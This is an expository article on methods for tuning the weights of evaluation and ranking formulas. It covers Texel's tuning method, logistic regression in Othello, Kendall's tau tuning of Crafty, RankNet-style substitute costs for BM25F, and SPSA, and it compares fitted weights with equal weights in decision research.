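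The biggest gain came from keeping positions where the quiescence score differed a lot from the score that Texel's full search had found during the game. The quiescence score is probably wrong in such positions, perhaps because it misses a threat, so Österlund had at first removed them, thinking they would only add noise. But the formula has to score positions like these all the time in real games, so without them the tuning data didn't match the positions where the program would use the weights.

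Zurichess' *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* (2016) reports a more systematic test with another chess program. Each run tuned the weights on two million positions from 350,000 very fast games, then played the tuned program against a fixed earlier version. Three runs with a default selection that included captures changed the program's strength by +10, −4 and 0 Elo. Three runs that left out captures and the positions just before them lost 23, 36 and 49 Elo. Removing drawn games also seemed to hurt slightly, but the difference was no larger than the spread between runs with the same selection.

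Österlund worried mainly that a component might correlate with winning without causing it. The search would then give that component a bonus, leading the program to choose positions that don't improve its chances. His search also returned some odd weights, such as a heavy penalty for a queen on one square.

The criterion also depends on how well the program already plays. If Texel couldn't checkmate with a bishop and a knight, all its games with that ending would be draws, and the search would favour weights that score the ending as a draw. However, the search can improve the weights for a feature whose value is already partly reflected in the program's play. A program with no bonus for the bishop pair, but with some general scoring of mobility, will probably still win more often than it loses when it has both bishops. The search will then give the bishop pair a bonus, which may rise again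 after more games are played with the new weights. Österlund counted it as an advantage that the method requires no games by stronger players.

### Three statistical models for Othello

Michael Buro was the first to fit a game program's weights with logistic regression. In *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions* (Buro, 1995), he compared it with two older statistical methods in Logistello, an Othello program that had won 12 of its 14 international tournaments. Logistello's 13 components measured mobility, roughly the number of moves a player has available, and patterns along the lines of the board.

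In all three models, the chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶠ), where *f* is a combination of the components. The models differ in how they find *f*.

Fisher's linear discriminant assumes that the components follow a normal distribution in won positions and another in lost positions, with different averages but the same spreads and correlations. In that case *f* is a weighted sum, and a formula gives the weights without any search:

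$$f(x)=(\mu_W-\mu_L)\,\Sigma^{-1}\Big(x-\frac{\mu_W+\mu_L}{2}\Big).$$

Here μ_W and μ_L are the components' averages in won and lost positions, and Σ contains their variances and covariances. Suppose the only component is mobility, which averages +2 in won positions and −2 in lost ones, with a variance of 8 in both. Its weight is then 4/8, or 0.5, so a position with a mobility of 2 has an *f* of 1 and a winning chance of 0.73.

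The quadratic discriminant lets the spreads and correlations differ between won and lost positions. This adds the squares and pairwise products of the components to *f*, each with its own weight.

Logistic regression makes no assumption about how the components are distributed. It assumes only that *f* is a weighted sum, and it looks for the weights that make the recorded results most probable. If *yᵢ* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and π*ᵢ* is the chance of winning that the weights imply, it maximises

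$$\sum_i \big[y_i\log\pi_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\big].$$

A computer has to do this step by step, but except in rare cases the sum has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. In the 2014 thread, Álvaro Begué suggested replacing Texel's squared error with the same measure, and wondered how different the weights would be.

Buro needed labelled positions, and he explains that games between strong players would not have been enough. Strong players all know which components matter and try to maximise them, so those components hardly vary in their games, and a statistical method would give them small weights. Holding a corner in Othello is a great advantage, for example, but a statistical method can only learn this from games in which players sometimes give corners away. Buro therefore used about 60,000 games played over two years by early versions of Logistello and another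 program, starting from mostly unbalanced openings. The programs made mistakes, so the final result wasn't always the right label for an early position. To reduce this problem, Buro had a program solve positions exactly from 20 moves before the end and passed corrected results back to the earlier positions that led to them.

He compared the three sets of weights in tournaments. Each pair of versions played 200 games, two from each of 100 nearly even openings, and swapped colours for the second game.

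| Pairing | Minutes per player | Wins, draws, losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic against quadratic | 30 and 30 | 116, 15, 69 | 61.8% |
| Fisher against quadratic | 30 and 30 | 112, 15, 73 | 59.8% |
| Logistic against Fisher | 30 and 30 | 93, 35, 72 | 55.3% |
| Logistic against Fisher | 30 and 36 | 86, 24, 90 | 49.0% |
| Logistic against quadratic | 30 and 45 | 88, 26, 86 | 50.5% |

By Buro's conservative test, only scores above 59% are statistically significant, so the two weighted sums clearly beat the quadratic formula, but the advantage of logistic regression over Fisher's method could be due to chance. The handicap matches suggest how large that advantage might be, since Fisher's version drew level with logistic regression when given 20% more time, and the quadratic version did so when given 50% more.

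The quadratic formula lost partly because it took longer to compute, which made the search about 20% slower. Its extra terms also didn't make it more accurate, because the spreads and correlations were almost the same in won and lost positions. Buro recommends comparing these before using a quadratic formula.

Other programmers tuned their weights to make the program choose the same moves as experts. Buro points out that this leaves the scale of the scores undetermined. Doubling every score or adding ten to each doesn't change which move is best, so scores from the opening and the endgame aren't comparable without some way to align them. Fitting the weights to game results avoids this, because a 0.7 chance of winning means the same at every stage. Logistello relied on comparisons between stages when it searched selectively and when it looked for alternatives in its opening book.

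### Scores with an order but no distance

Squared error depends on how far each prediction is from the result. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland (2005), in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, argue that the distances between chess scores may not be meaningful. To compare two positions, a program only has to determine which is better. Cubing every score would change the distances between scores, but a plain search would still choose the same moves.

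The ratings that Gomboc and colleagues used as their criterion had no defined distances between them either. They came from the annotators of *Chess Informant*, a series of volumes covering important games, who rate positions with seven symbols, from a decisive advantage for Black through equality to a decisive advantage for White. To calculate a squared error, the researchers would have had to number the symbols from 1 to 7 and treat all the steps as equal, and they saw no justification for that.

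Chess programs do use distances between scores. The formula adds its components together, and the search often skips a move whose score falls more than a set threshold below the best one. Gomboc and colleagues respond that programmers set these thresholds by trial and error anyway, and that distances are nearly meaningful in balanced positions, where most games are decided. Either way, a method that uses only the order of the scores also works when their distances are meaningful.

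So they tuned the weights to maximise Kendall's tau between the annotators' symbols and the scores of Crafty, then the strongest open-source chess program. They first checked that tau rises with the quality of the scores. On 649,698 positions, tau was 0.21 when Crafty looked one half-move ahead, and it rose with each extra half-move, to 0.64 at ten. Programs play better when they look further ahead, so this supports using tau as a guide.

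The tuning used 32,768 of the positions, which form about 537 million pairs. Counting the concordant pairs was quick because the method used a table of running totals instead of comparing the pairs one at a time. Crafty took much longer, about two minutes, to score all the positions under one set of weights, even with a very short search of each.

Tau changes only when two scores swap places, so it moves in jumps and has no slope to calculate. Gomboc and colleagues instead measured tau at the current weight and at one value on either side of it, initially 1% away. If the three values of tau were about equal, they left the weight alone. If tau rose steadily in one direction, they moved the weight that way by at most three times the distance between the test points. If tau was lowest at the current weight, they moved the weight to whichever of the other two points had the higher tau.

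If tau was highest at the middle weight, they fitted a parabola through the three points and moved the weight to its peak. Suppose tau is 0.4000 with a knight weight of 297, 0.4006 with 300 and 0.4004 with 303. The parabola peaks at 300.75, slightly towards the better end. For 11 weights, each step of the search requires 23 settings: the current one and two for each weight. In an earlier report on the work, *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, Gomboc, Marsland and Buro (2004) note that computers can measure these settings in parallel.

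To test the search, researchers set 11 of Crafty's most important weights to 50, which ruined its play, and then had the search retune them. Each tuned version played 400 games against Crafty with its original hand-tuned weights.

| Steps of the search | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against hand-tuned weights | 2.4% | 6.9% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 44.6% | 49.5% |

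After 300 steps, the search had matched, but not clearly surpassed, weights that Crafty's author had adjusted by hand over years of games against grandmasters. All the other weights in the formula kept their hand-tuned values.

A second run started from the hand-tuned weights and made them worse. Tau kept rising, while the weight on king safety grew to almost four times its original value and a related weight fell so far that Crafty's evaluation depended heavily on its own king's safety and not at all on its opponent's. After 125 steps, the tuned version scored 34% in a 60-game match against the original.

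Gomboc and colleagues traced this to the mix of positions. The sample contained about four times as many positions with a decisive advantage for White as with a slight advantage for Black. Since every pair counted equally, the search could raise tau by getting the common types right, even if that made it worse on the rare ones. When they repeated the run with the same number of positions for each symbol and each side to move, the odd behaviour disappeared and the tuned versions mostly scored close to 50%.

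One weight still moved far from its original value in the balanced run. Crafty's author had included a penalty for positions full of blocked pawns because he tested the program against people on internet chess servers, and people handle such positions better than computers do. The annotators had no reason to rate these positions lower, so the search reduced the penalty. The author and the annotators were judging different things, and a higher tau couldn't show whose judgment Crafty should follow.

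### A substitute for a metric with no slope

Search engines have the same difficulty with jumps, because users care about the order of the results, not the scores behind it. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is a common measure of that order. In *Optimisation Methods for Ranking Functions with Multiple Parameters* (Taylor, Zaragoza and colleagues, 2006), human judges grade documents at five levels, worth 31, 15, 7, 3 and 0 points. NDCG divides the points of the document at rank *j* by log(1 + *j*), adds up the results for the top ten documents, and divides the total by the highest possible total for that query.

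Suppose a search engine ranks an irrelevant document with a score of 4.0 above a relevant one with a score of 3.9. The NDCG is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. If a change in the weights narrows the gap from 0.1 to 0.05, the order and the NDCG stay the same. The NDCG jumps to 1 when the documents swap places. A method that adjusts the weights by following the slope of the NDCG therefore can't detect that narrowing the gap was progress.

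Taylor and colleagues used a substitute that does have a slope, which they took from a method called RankNet. For each pair of documents where the judges preferred one to the other, let *Y* be the score of the worse document minus the score of the better one. The cost of the pair is

$$C(Y)=\log\big(1+e^{Y}\big).$$

In the example, narrowing the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the loss from 0.744 to 0.718. The loss keeps falling after the documents swap places, though more and more slowly, so the search also pushes their scores apart.

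The formula they tuned was BM25F, which scores how well a document matches the words in a query. It counts matches separately in four fields: the title, the body, the web address and the text of links that point to the page. The score is

$$F=\sum_t I_t\,\frac{f_t}{k+f_t},\qquad f_t=\sum_s\frac{w_s\,f_{ts}}{1-b_s+b_s\,l_s/\bar l_s}.$$

*I*ₜ is larger for rarer words, *f*ₜₛ is how often word *t* occurs in field *s*, and *w*ₛ is the weight of that field. The fraction with *k* makes each further occurrence count for less. With *k* = 1, a word whose weighted count is 1 gets half of its maximum contribution, and one with a count of 10 gets 91%. *l*ₛ is the field's length, *l̄*ₛ is the average length, and *b*ₛ sets how much the formula marks down fields that are longer than average.

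Taylor and colleagues tuned the four field weights, the four values of *b*ₛ and a weight for a link-based measure of page quality. They kept *k* fixed because multiplying *k* and all the field weights by the same number leaves the scores unchanged. Österlund had to fix *K* for the same reason. They also tuned a smaller version with two adjustable numbers and a larger one with 375, mostly weights for additional weak components.

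They compared the substitute with a search that used NDCG directly. This search tried a range of values for each number in turn, then tried moving all of them together in the direction that had looked most promising. Both methods trained on 16 to 2,048 queries from a commercial search engine and were tested on 512 others.

With two adjustable numbers, both methods reached an NDCG of about 0.30, hardly better than the starting values. With nine adjustable numbers, the starting values gave 0.27, and training on 64 queries raised this to 0.328 with the direct search and 0.333 with the substitute. Training on 2,048 queries gave almost the same figures.

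With 375 numbers to tune, the direct search was too slow for ordinary computers, but the substitute still worked. The formula it tuned had an NDCG of 0.355 with 64 training queries and 0.398 with 2,048. This large formula was significantly better than the nine-number formula with at least 256 training queries, and significantly worse with 45 or fewer.

Taylor and colleagues' plots of both measures, for the version with two numbers, help explain why minimising the substitute worked as well as maximising NDCG. On 64 training queries, NDCG had many small peaks that came from the particular queries. The substitute was smooth, and its shape closely resembled that of NDCG on the 512 test queries. The search followed the substitute's slope, but they used NDCG on a separate set of queries to choose which stage of the search to keep, so weights that were good only by the substitute measure would fail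 this check.

Texel's squared error is also a substitute, because Österlund ultimately wanted to win games, not predict their results. He tested the tuned weights in 32,000-game matches, as Taylor and colleagues tested theirs by measuring NDCG on separate queries.

### Tuning by playing games

Some parameters can't be fitted to labelled positions. In a chess program, for example, some parameters control when to abandon a line of play or search it further, and no position can be labelled with a correct value for them. Even evaluation weights may be so deeply embedded in the code that nobody can write a formula for how performance depends on them. The programmer then has to treat the program as a black box, changing its settings and observing how well it plays.

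The obvious approach is to test each weight separately. For weight *i*, the search measures performance *f* with the weight raised by *c* and again with it lowered by *c*, then divides the difference by 2*c*. With 400 weights, each step requires 800 measurements, or 800,000 games if each measurement is a match of 1,000 games.

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, needs only two measurements per step, however many weights there are. It tosses a coin for each weight and sets Δ*ᵢ* to +1 or −1. It then measures performance with all the weights θ moved by *c* in the chosen directions, and again with all of them moved the opposite way. The estimated slope and the new value for each weight are

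$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(\theta+c\Delta)-f(\theta-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i},\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\alpha\,\hat g_i,$$

where α controls the size of the step.

Suppose a bishop and a knight each have a weight of 300, *c* is 10, and the coin tosses give +1 for the bishop and −1 for the knight. One version of the program plays with weights of 310 and 290 and scores 52% against a reference opponent. The other plays with 290 and 310 and scores 48%. The estimated slope is 0.04/20 = 0.002 for the bishop and −0.002 for the knight. With α = 1,000, the weights become 302 and 298.

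A single step can't tell whether the bishop or the knight made the difference. For small changes, the estimate for weight *i* is approximately

$$\hat g_i\approx g_i+\sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i},$$

where *g* holds the true slopes. The sum contains the effects of all the other weights, but each enters with a random sign, so over many steps they cancel out. SPSA saves games on each step at the cost of less reliable steps. Programmers usually make α and *c* smaller as the search proceeds, so that the errors average out and the weights settle.

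Luck in the games adds more noise. A gain of 5 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to only 50.7%. Without draws, the standard error of a score after *n* games is about 0.5/√*n*, so a gain of this size reaches two standard errors only after about 19,000 games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, telling two closely matched versions apart can also take several tens of thousands of games. Stockfish's developers limit the computing time by playing very fast games and stopping a match as soon as the result is clear enough.

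Poker is harder still, because the cards affect the outcome so much. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Universal parameter optimisation in games based on SPSA*, found that plain SPSA made no progress on their poker program within the computing time they had. They then reduced the noise, partly by dealing the same cards to both versions so that the difference between their results depended more on how they played. They also adapted the step size separately for each weight, using only the sign of the estimated slope, and reused results from earlier measurements. With these changes, SPSA increased the program's average winnings per game by up to 0.19 of a small bet (the smaller of the fixed bet sizes) and was competitive with the other methods they tried.

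Jon Dart, who writes the chess program Arasan, had less success with CLOP, another black-box method. He reported in Likens's thread that he tuned a few numbers at a time over 40,000 games or more, then checked the result in about 35,000 further games. The new values failed this check fairly often. Österlund guessed that CLOP would need at least ten years to tune Texel's 400 weights reliably, though he hadn't calculated it.

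Black-box methods have an advantage over fitting labelled positions because they measure how the formula performs together with the rest of the program. The weights that best predict results may not be the ones that work best with a particular search.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods by what they require. The numbers of weights are those in the experiments above and not upper limits.

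| Method | Data needed | Weights handled | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texel's method | Positions with game results, here 8.8 million from 64,000 games | About 400 | A logistic curve links scores to results |
| Logistic regression | Positions with results, here from about 60,000 games | 13 components, with separate weights for each stage of the game | A weighted sum determines the odds of winning |
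| Fisher's discriminant | The same | The same | Components are normally distributed, with equal spreads and correlations in won and lost positions |
| Quadratic discriminant | The same | The same components, plus their squares and products | Components are normally distributed, but spreads and correlations may differ |
| Maximising tau | Positions that people have put in order, here 32,768 | 11 | Only the order of the scores matters |
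| Substitute cost | Pairs with a known order, here from 16 to 2,048 queries | 2 to 375 | Lowering the substitute cost also improves the real metric |
| SPSA | No labels, but very many games | Any number in principle, though noise limits it | Small changes in the weights change performance smoothly |

If labelled data are available, fitting the weights to them usually takes much less computation than playing new games for every step. For a handful of weights, searching directly on the real metric is simple and needs no substitute metric. Black-box search is most useful for parameters that have no labels, such as those that control how a program searches.

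The chess results are now mostly of historical interest, because the top programs no longer use hand-written evaluation formulas. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network instead in 2017. Stockfish, the leading open-source program, added a neural network alongside its hand-written formula in version 12 (September 2020) and removed the formula in version 16.1 (February 2024).

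## When do tuned weights beat equal or expert-set weights?

Searching for weights takes data and effort, so tuned weights ought to beat equal weights, the simplest alternative. Equal weighting means putting all the components on a common scale, orienting them so that a higher value is better, and adding them up. It needs no search and no criterion. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) quotes a remark by Bert Green that test makers have done this since the US Army's Alpha test in the First World War. They add up the points for each question, and most attempts to weight the questions differently have brought little improvement.

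### Judges, equal weights and fitted weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports five comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan had summarised in 1974. In the first, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. In the next two, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures. The fourth used admission test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college to predict how the Oregon faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. In the fifth, people used the size, shape and greyness of ellipses to estimate values that the experimenters had set by a formula.

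The table gives each method's correlation with the criterion.

| Criterion | Judges | Weights inferred from judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
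| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The researchers inferred each judge's weights by finding the weighted sum that best reproduced the judge's predictions; the judges didn't set any weights themselves. This sum predicted the criterion better than the judge did, probably because it applied the judge's policy without the judge's inconsistency. But random weights with signs fixed in advance did about as well. Dawes had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that random weights beat real judges. Equal weights always did better than both the judges and the weights inferred from them.

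The evidence that equal weights beat fitted ones is weaker. The two rows on grades cover the same students, so they count only once. The ellipse formula treated its three components alike, so equal weights were almost certain to win. For the faculty ratings, half of the 111 students were used to fit the weights, leaving about 55 to test them, and a correlation from so few people has a standard error of more than 0.1. The admissions committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students. Fitted weights won clearly in the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per weight, compared with nine students per weight in the grades data.

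Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing components and at knowing which direction is better for each, but bad at combining them. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a fitted combination of the features they had coded did.

### Why equal weights lose so little

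Accuracy changes little near the best weights. In the simplest case, given by Wainer, a single standardised component correlates at 0.9 with the criterion, so its best weight is 0.9 and it explains 81% of the variance. Using a weight of 0.8 or 1.0 lowers this to 80%, because the loss is the square of the error in the weight.

He then considers *k* uncorrelated components whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces all of them with 0.5. The expected loss is *k*/48 of the total variance, or about 2% per component. (Wainer printed *k*/96, but his calculation leaves out the uniform density, which is 2 on this interval.) About three uncorrelated components with weights of this size would already explain most of the criterion, so the theorem doesn't settle what happens in a formula with ten.

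Correlation between the components matters more. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, works out the case of two standardised components with true weights *w* and 1 − *w*. If they correlate at ρ, the equal-weight score correlates with the ideal score at

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{(1+\rho)/2}{1-2(1-\rho)\,w(1-w)}}.$$

With two uncorrelated components and one true weight three times the other, *r* is 0.89. If the components correlate at 0.5, it rises to 0.96. Even when one component should get all the weight, *r* can't fall below √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the components. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 0.87. McClelland attributes this lower bound to work by Einhorn and Hogarth in 1975. The bound falls as components are added, to 0.74 for ten that all correlate at 0.5 with each other.

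### What fitting costs

Fitted weights lose accuracy because they reflect the luck of the sample. Suppose the best possible weights would give a correlation of *R* with the criterion. Ordinary regression on *n* independent cases then loses roughly

$$\frac{(k-1)(1-R^2)}{n\,R^2}$$

of the variance that the best weights would explain. This is a large-sample approximation. The correlation between the components doesn't appear in it. When two components overlap, regression can't tell which of them deserves the credit, so the separate weights become unstable, but their errors largely cancel in the sum.

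In one example, two components have true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, correlate at 0.5, and have an *R* of 0.4, which is typical of predictions about students. Equal weights give a correlation of 0.384 with the criterion, a loss of 0.016. Weights fitted to 25 cases give about 0.356, a loss of 0.044. With 200 cases, fitting loses less than equal weighting, only about 0.005. The table shows where the two methods perform equally well.

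| Correlation between components | Correlation with criterion, equal weights | Cases at which fitted weights catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.395 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 0.384 | 68 |
| 0 | 0.358 | 26 |
| −0.5 | 0.302 | 12 |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because the approximation is poor for so few cases.

Published estimates of how much data tuned weights need to beat equal weights differ widely. Dawes put it at 15 or 20 cases per component. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, derived weights from each sample, and tested them on the full set. They advise against regression unless there are more than 100 cases per component or the prediction error is very small by the standards of social science. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and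 Decision-Making Studies*, found nearly the opposite in simulations. Equal weights won only when there were fewer than about 50 cases in total and the true weights were all positive and not too far apart.

Much of this disagreement may come from differences in how predictable the criterion was. If equal weights would lose 5% of the explainable variance, the formula above implies that regression needs about 105 cases for each component after the first when *R* is 0.4, 21 when it is 0.7 and four when it is 0.91. Newman prints a three-component example with an *R* of 0.91 before he adds measurement error, but few social scientists can predict anything that well.

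*Simpler Isn't Better* partly replicates Dana and Dawes's simulations and challenges their advice more directly. When the simulated data stay within a range plausible for the social sciences, equal weights can perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes described. The paper recommends keeping ordinary regression except in the very rare case where the researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters relate to each other.

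A blog post, *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* (2018), accepts that simple weights can outperform regression but criticises Dana and Dawes for not explaining why. Equal weights are biased but have no sampling error, so they predict better than regression weights when cases are few and noisy. They lose this advantage as data accumulate, because the sampling error of regression weights shrinks and the bias of equal weights remains. The post also objects that Dana and Dawes tested the weights on data that included the cases used to fit them. But that overlap would have favoured regression, so it can't explain why the simple weights did better.

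A related result, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle, is that a plain average of several forecasts often does as well as, or better than, an average weighted by each forecaster's record. Forecasters tend to miss the same surprises, which makes their forecasts correlate, and their records are usually short, both of which favour equal weights. The forecasting researcher Andreas Graefe, quoted in a blog post that borrows Dawes's title, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, similarly finds that weighting adds little when there are many components and the data are few and noisy. He considers fitted weights useful when there are few components and the data are plentiful and reliable.

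### Components that pull against each other

In the table above, equal weights do worst when the components are negatively correlated. McClelland argues that this is normal when someone has to choose between options. For a commuter, for example, the cheap ways to travel are mostly slow. Even when two components correlate positively overall, as test scores and college grades do, an admissions committee needs a formula only to compare applicants when one is better on the first component and the other is better on the second.

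McClelland therefore drops every option that some other option beats or equals on both components. For typical trade-offs, the two components of the remaining options correlate between −0.7 and −1. If the correlation is −0.93 and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights account for only 12% of the variance in the ideal scores. At that correlation, ignoring the less important component works better than equal weighting whenever the more important one has a true weight above 0.58.

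These correlations exaggerate the practical damage. McClelland's −0.93 comes from options spread along a quarter-circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With equal weights, the top option is the middle one, which has 0.71 on each component. By the true weights, that option is worth 0.71 and the best option is worth 0.79, so the choice still has 89% of the best possible value even though the ranking is badly wrong. Whether equal weights are good enough therefore depends on whether the formula is used to rank all the options or just to find a good one.

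Denver's choice of a police bullet in the 1970s is used as evidence on both sides. The police wanted more stopping power, and opponents feared worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman had ballistics experts rate bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. The city accepted the resulting bullet, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure.

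Dawes considered this a success for equal weights. McClelland points out that stopping power and safety had a correlation of −0.98, and weights matter most when the correlation is this negative. The two kinds of risk were also almost perfectly correlated with each other, so "equal" weights in effect counted safety twice. The new bullet beat the old one on every count, so any positive weights would have ranked it higher. But for eight of the bullets, no other bullet both had more stopping power and caused less harm, and the weights determined which of the eight came first.

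### Unknown signs and awkward scales

Equal weighting also requires knowing whether a higher value is better or worse for each component. Suppose ten uncorrelated components are equally useful. Giving one the wrong sign lowers the score's correlation with the ideal score from 1 to 0.8, and giving two the wrong sign lowers it to 0.6. Wainer advises leaving out any component whose direction is uncertain. That is sensible with little data, but with a lot of data a search can find the sign and keep the component's information. A small sample is less reliable for finding the sign because, as Newman warns, regression on correlated components can return the wrong one.

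The scale of a variable can matter as much as the sign of its weight. In a study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74% of the time, and weighted sums inferred from their judgements were right 72% of the time, an apparent exception to the usual pattern of such formulas beating the judges. But many of the ratios had a few extreme values. After another researcher rescaled the ratios, 72% of the inferred formulas beat the officers they came from. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did better still, classifying 80% of the firms correctly.

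### Deep Thought and Chinook

In chess, equal weights are not a serious competitor. Crafty scored 2.4% with 11 equal weights in the experiment by Gomboc and colleagues, but that wasn't a fair test of equal weighting, because nobody had first put the components on a common scale. Even so, chess programmers need equal weights less than an admissions committee does, because they have a common unit, the pawn, and know many of the trade-offs. *Tuning the evaluation function* (1997), David Eppstein's lecture notes at UC Irvine, gives the example that a rook should be worth more than a bishop and one pawn but less than a bishop and two pawns. Automated tuning in chess therefore has to beat weights that an expert has improved over many games.

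Deep Thought, a leading chess machine of the late 1980s, is the best-known early success of automated tuning. Its developers tuned the formula to choose the same moves as masters. Anantharaman (1997) tested the method by having a software version play 500-game matches against a fixed program. About a week of tuning from scratch gave 98% of the formula's performance. Tuning from the best weights used so far added 34 rating points.

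A gain of 34 points raises the expected score from 50% to about 55%. In a 500-game match without draws, the standard error of the score is 2.2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such matches is 3.2. If each set of weights played only one match, the gain is about one and a half standard errors, or somewhat more if many games were drawn. It is therefore less certain than Texel's gains, which were measured in 32,000-game tests.

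Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the same approach in 1990 on Chinook, their checkers program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, nothing they tried was as good as their hand-tuned weights. The wiki gives no reason. Buro's objection to expert games, that the important components hardly vary in them, may apply. Chinook's hand-set weights may also have been close to the best ones already. Tuning would then have had little to gain, because weights near the optimum perform almost equally well, and fitting errors could easily have outweighed that gain.

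John Stanback tuned his chess program Zarkov with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of weight settings, combines pairs of them with small random changes, and discards those that perform badly. The resulting piece values were reasonable but worse than the hand-tuned ones. Stanback had run only 2,000 to 3,000 games. Eppstein thinks this was far too few, and concludes that the method needs either many rounds or good starting weights.

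Game results can't show which weights are better if they are all the same, however many games are played. Eppstein also describes an Othello program that learned by playing a fixed opponent. When the opponent moved at random, the program soon won every game and stopped improving. It lost every game against a sophisticated opponent and never began to learn. The program used a neural network, but the same difficulty would affect a formula.

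### Ten components and 200 judged cases

Someone with ten components and 200 judged cases has 20 cases per weight, which is enough by Dawes's early rule but far too few by the later one. The cases also have to be independent. Ten translations of each of 20 sentences provide less information than translations of 200 different sentences.

The first step is to standardise the components, set their signs from prior knowledge, and check how well their unweighted sum agrees with the criterion. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"* recommends using scarce data for testing before using any for fitting. Equal weights need no fitting, so all 200 cases can be used for testing.

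The result helps estimate how much explainable variance fitting would lose. If the best attainable correlation is about 0.4, fitting ten weights to 200 cases would lose about 24% of that variance. At 0.6 the loss is 8%, and at 0.8 it is 2.5%. So if the plain sum reaches 0.6 or more, fitting all ten weights is worth trying. If it reaches only about 0.4, it is better to keep equal weights unless some components clearly conflict.

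In that case it is safer to sort the ten components into about four groups by what they measure, average each group, and fit only four weights, which cuts the expected loss from 24% to 8%. The analyst has to choose the groups before looking at the criterion. Ingo Althöfer proved a theorem that supports using fewer weights. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it shows that for any weighted sum of many components, a small subset of them with the right weights is almost as good as the full sum.

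Fitted weights should replace equal ones only if their scores correlate clearly better with the criterion on cases left out of the fitting. With 200 cases and two scores that correlate at 0.9 with each other, chance can easily produce a difference of 0.05 between their correlations with the criterion. In that case, a lead of less than about 0.06 is not a good reason to give up equal weights.

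## How can a better fit distort the weights, and what limits prevent it?

Peter Österlund's tuning made Texel almost 100 Elo stronger, but he found that several of the new weights made little sense as chess. His post, reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki, lists a penalty of 128 centipawns, more than a pawn, for a white queen on b7 in the middlegame. A white knight on a8 had a penalty of 223, while a white king on b8, deep in enemy territory, had a bonus of 200. The bonus for a pawn race that only one side can win was just 157, although the winner gets a new queen.

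### A weight that covers for a missing component

Österlund hadn't investigated these values, but he had a likely explanation for the queen. Early in the game, a white queen on b7 has almost always just taken a "poisoned pawn" there. Black attacks the queen with a rook, forcing it to move, and the rook then wins a pawn back. Texel's formula had no component for this situation, so the optimisation lowered the closest available weight, the one for a queen on b7.

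Suppose nine in ten positions with a queen on b7 are of this kind, and are worth 150 centipawns less than the rest of the formula implies. In the tenth, the queen is there for a good reason, and the position is worth 70 more. The best single weight is roughly the average, 0.9 × (−150) + 0.1 × 70 = −128. It is wrong by 22 centipawns in the common case and 198 in the rare one, compared with 150 and 70 if the square had no weight. The weight therefore improves the fit, but it also keeps the program from playing its queen to b7 when the move is good.

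Restricting this weight would only move the error back to the common case. The formula needs a separate component to recognise the poisoned pawn. With −220 for that component and +70 for a queen on b7, the formula scores both kinds of position correctly.

A programmer can look for missing components by examining the residuals, the differences between the actual results and the predicted ones. In this example the average residual for a queen on b7 is zero, because the weight makes the two errors cancel. The problem shows up only if the programmer splits these positions, say by whether a rook can attack the queen. Results are then slightly worse than predicted in one group and much better in the other. Österlund thought of applying data mining to Texel's residuals but didn't know how well it would work, and suspected that testing well-known chess principles might be more productive.

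He gave no explanation for the knight or the king. A knight on a8 has perhaps just captured a rook in the corner and can't get out again, in which case the fault would be a component missing from the formula. A white king on b8 in a middlegame must be so rare that a handful of games could have determined its bonus, and the fault there would be too little data. Because the faults differ, anyone correcting an odd weight has to investigate its cause first.

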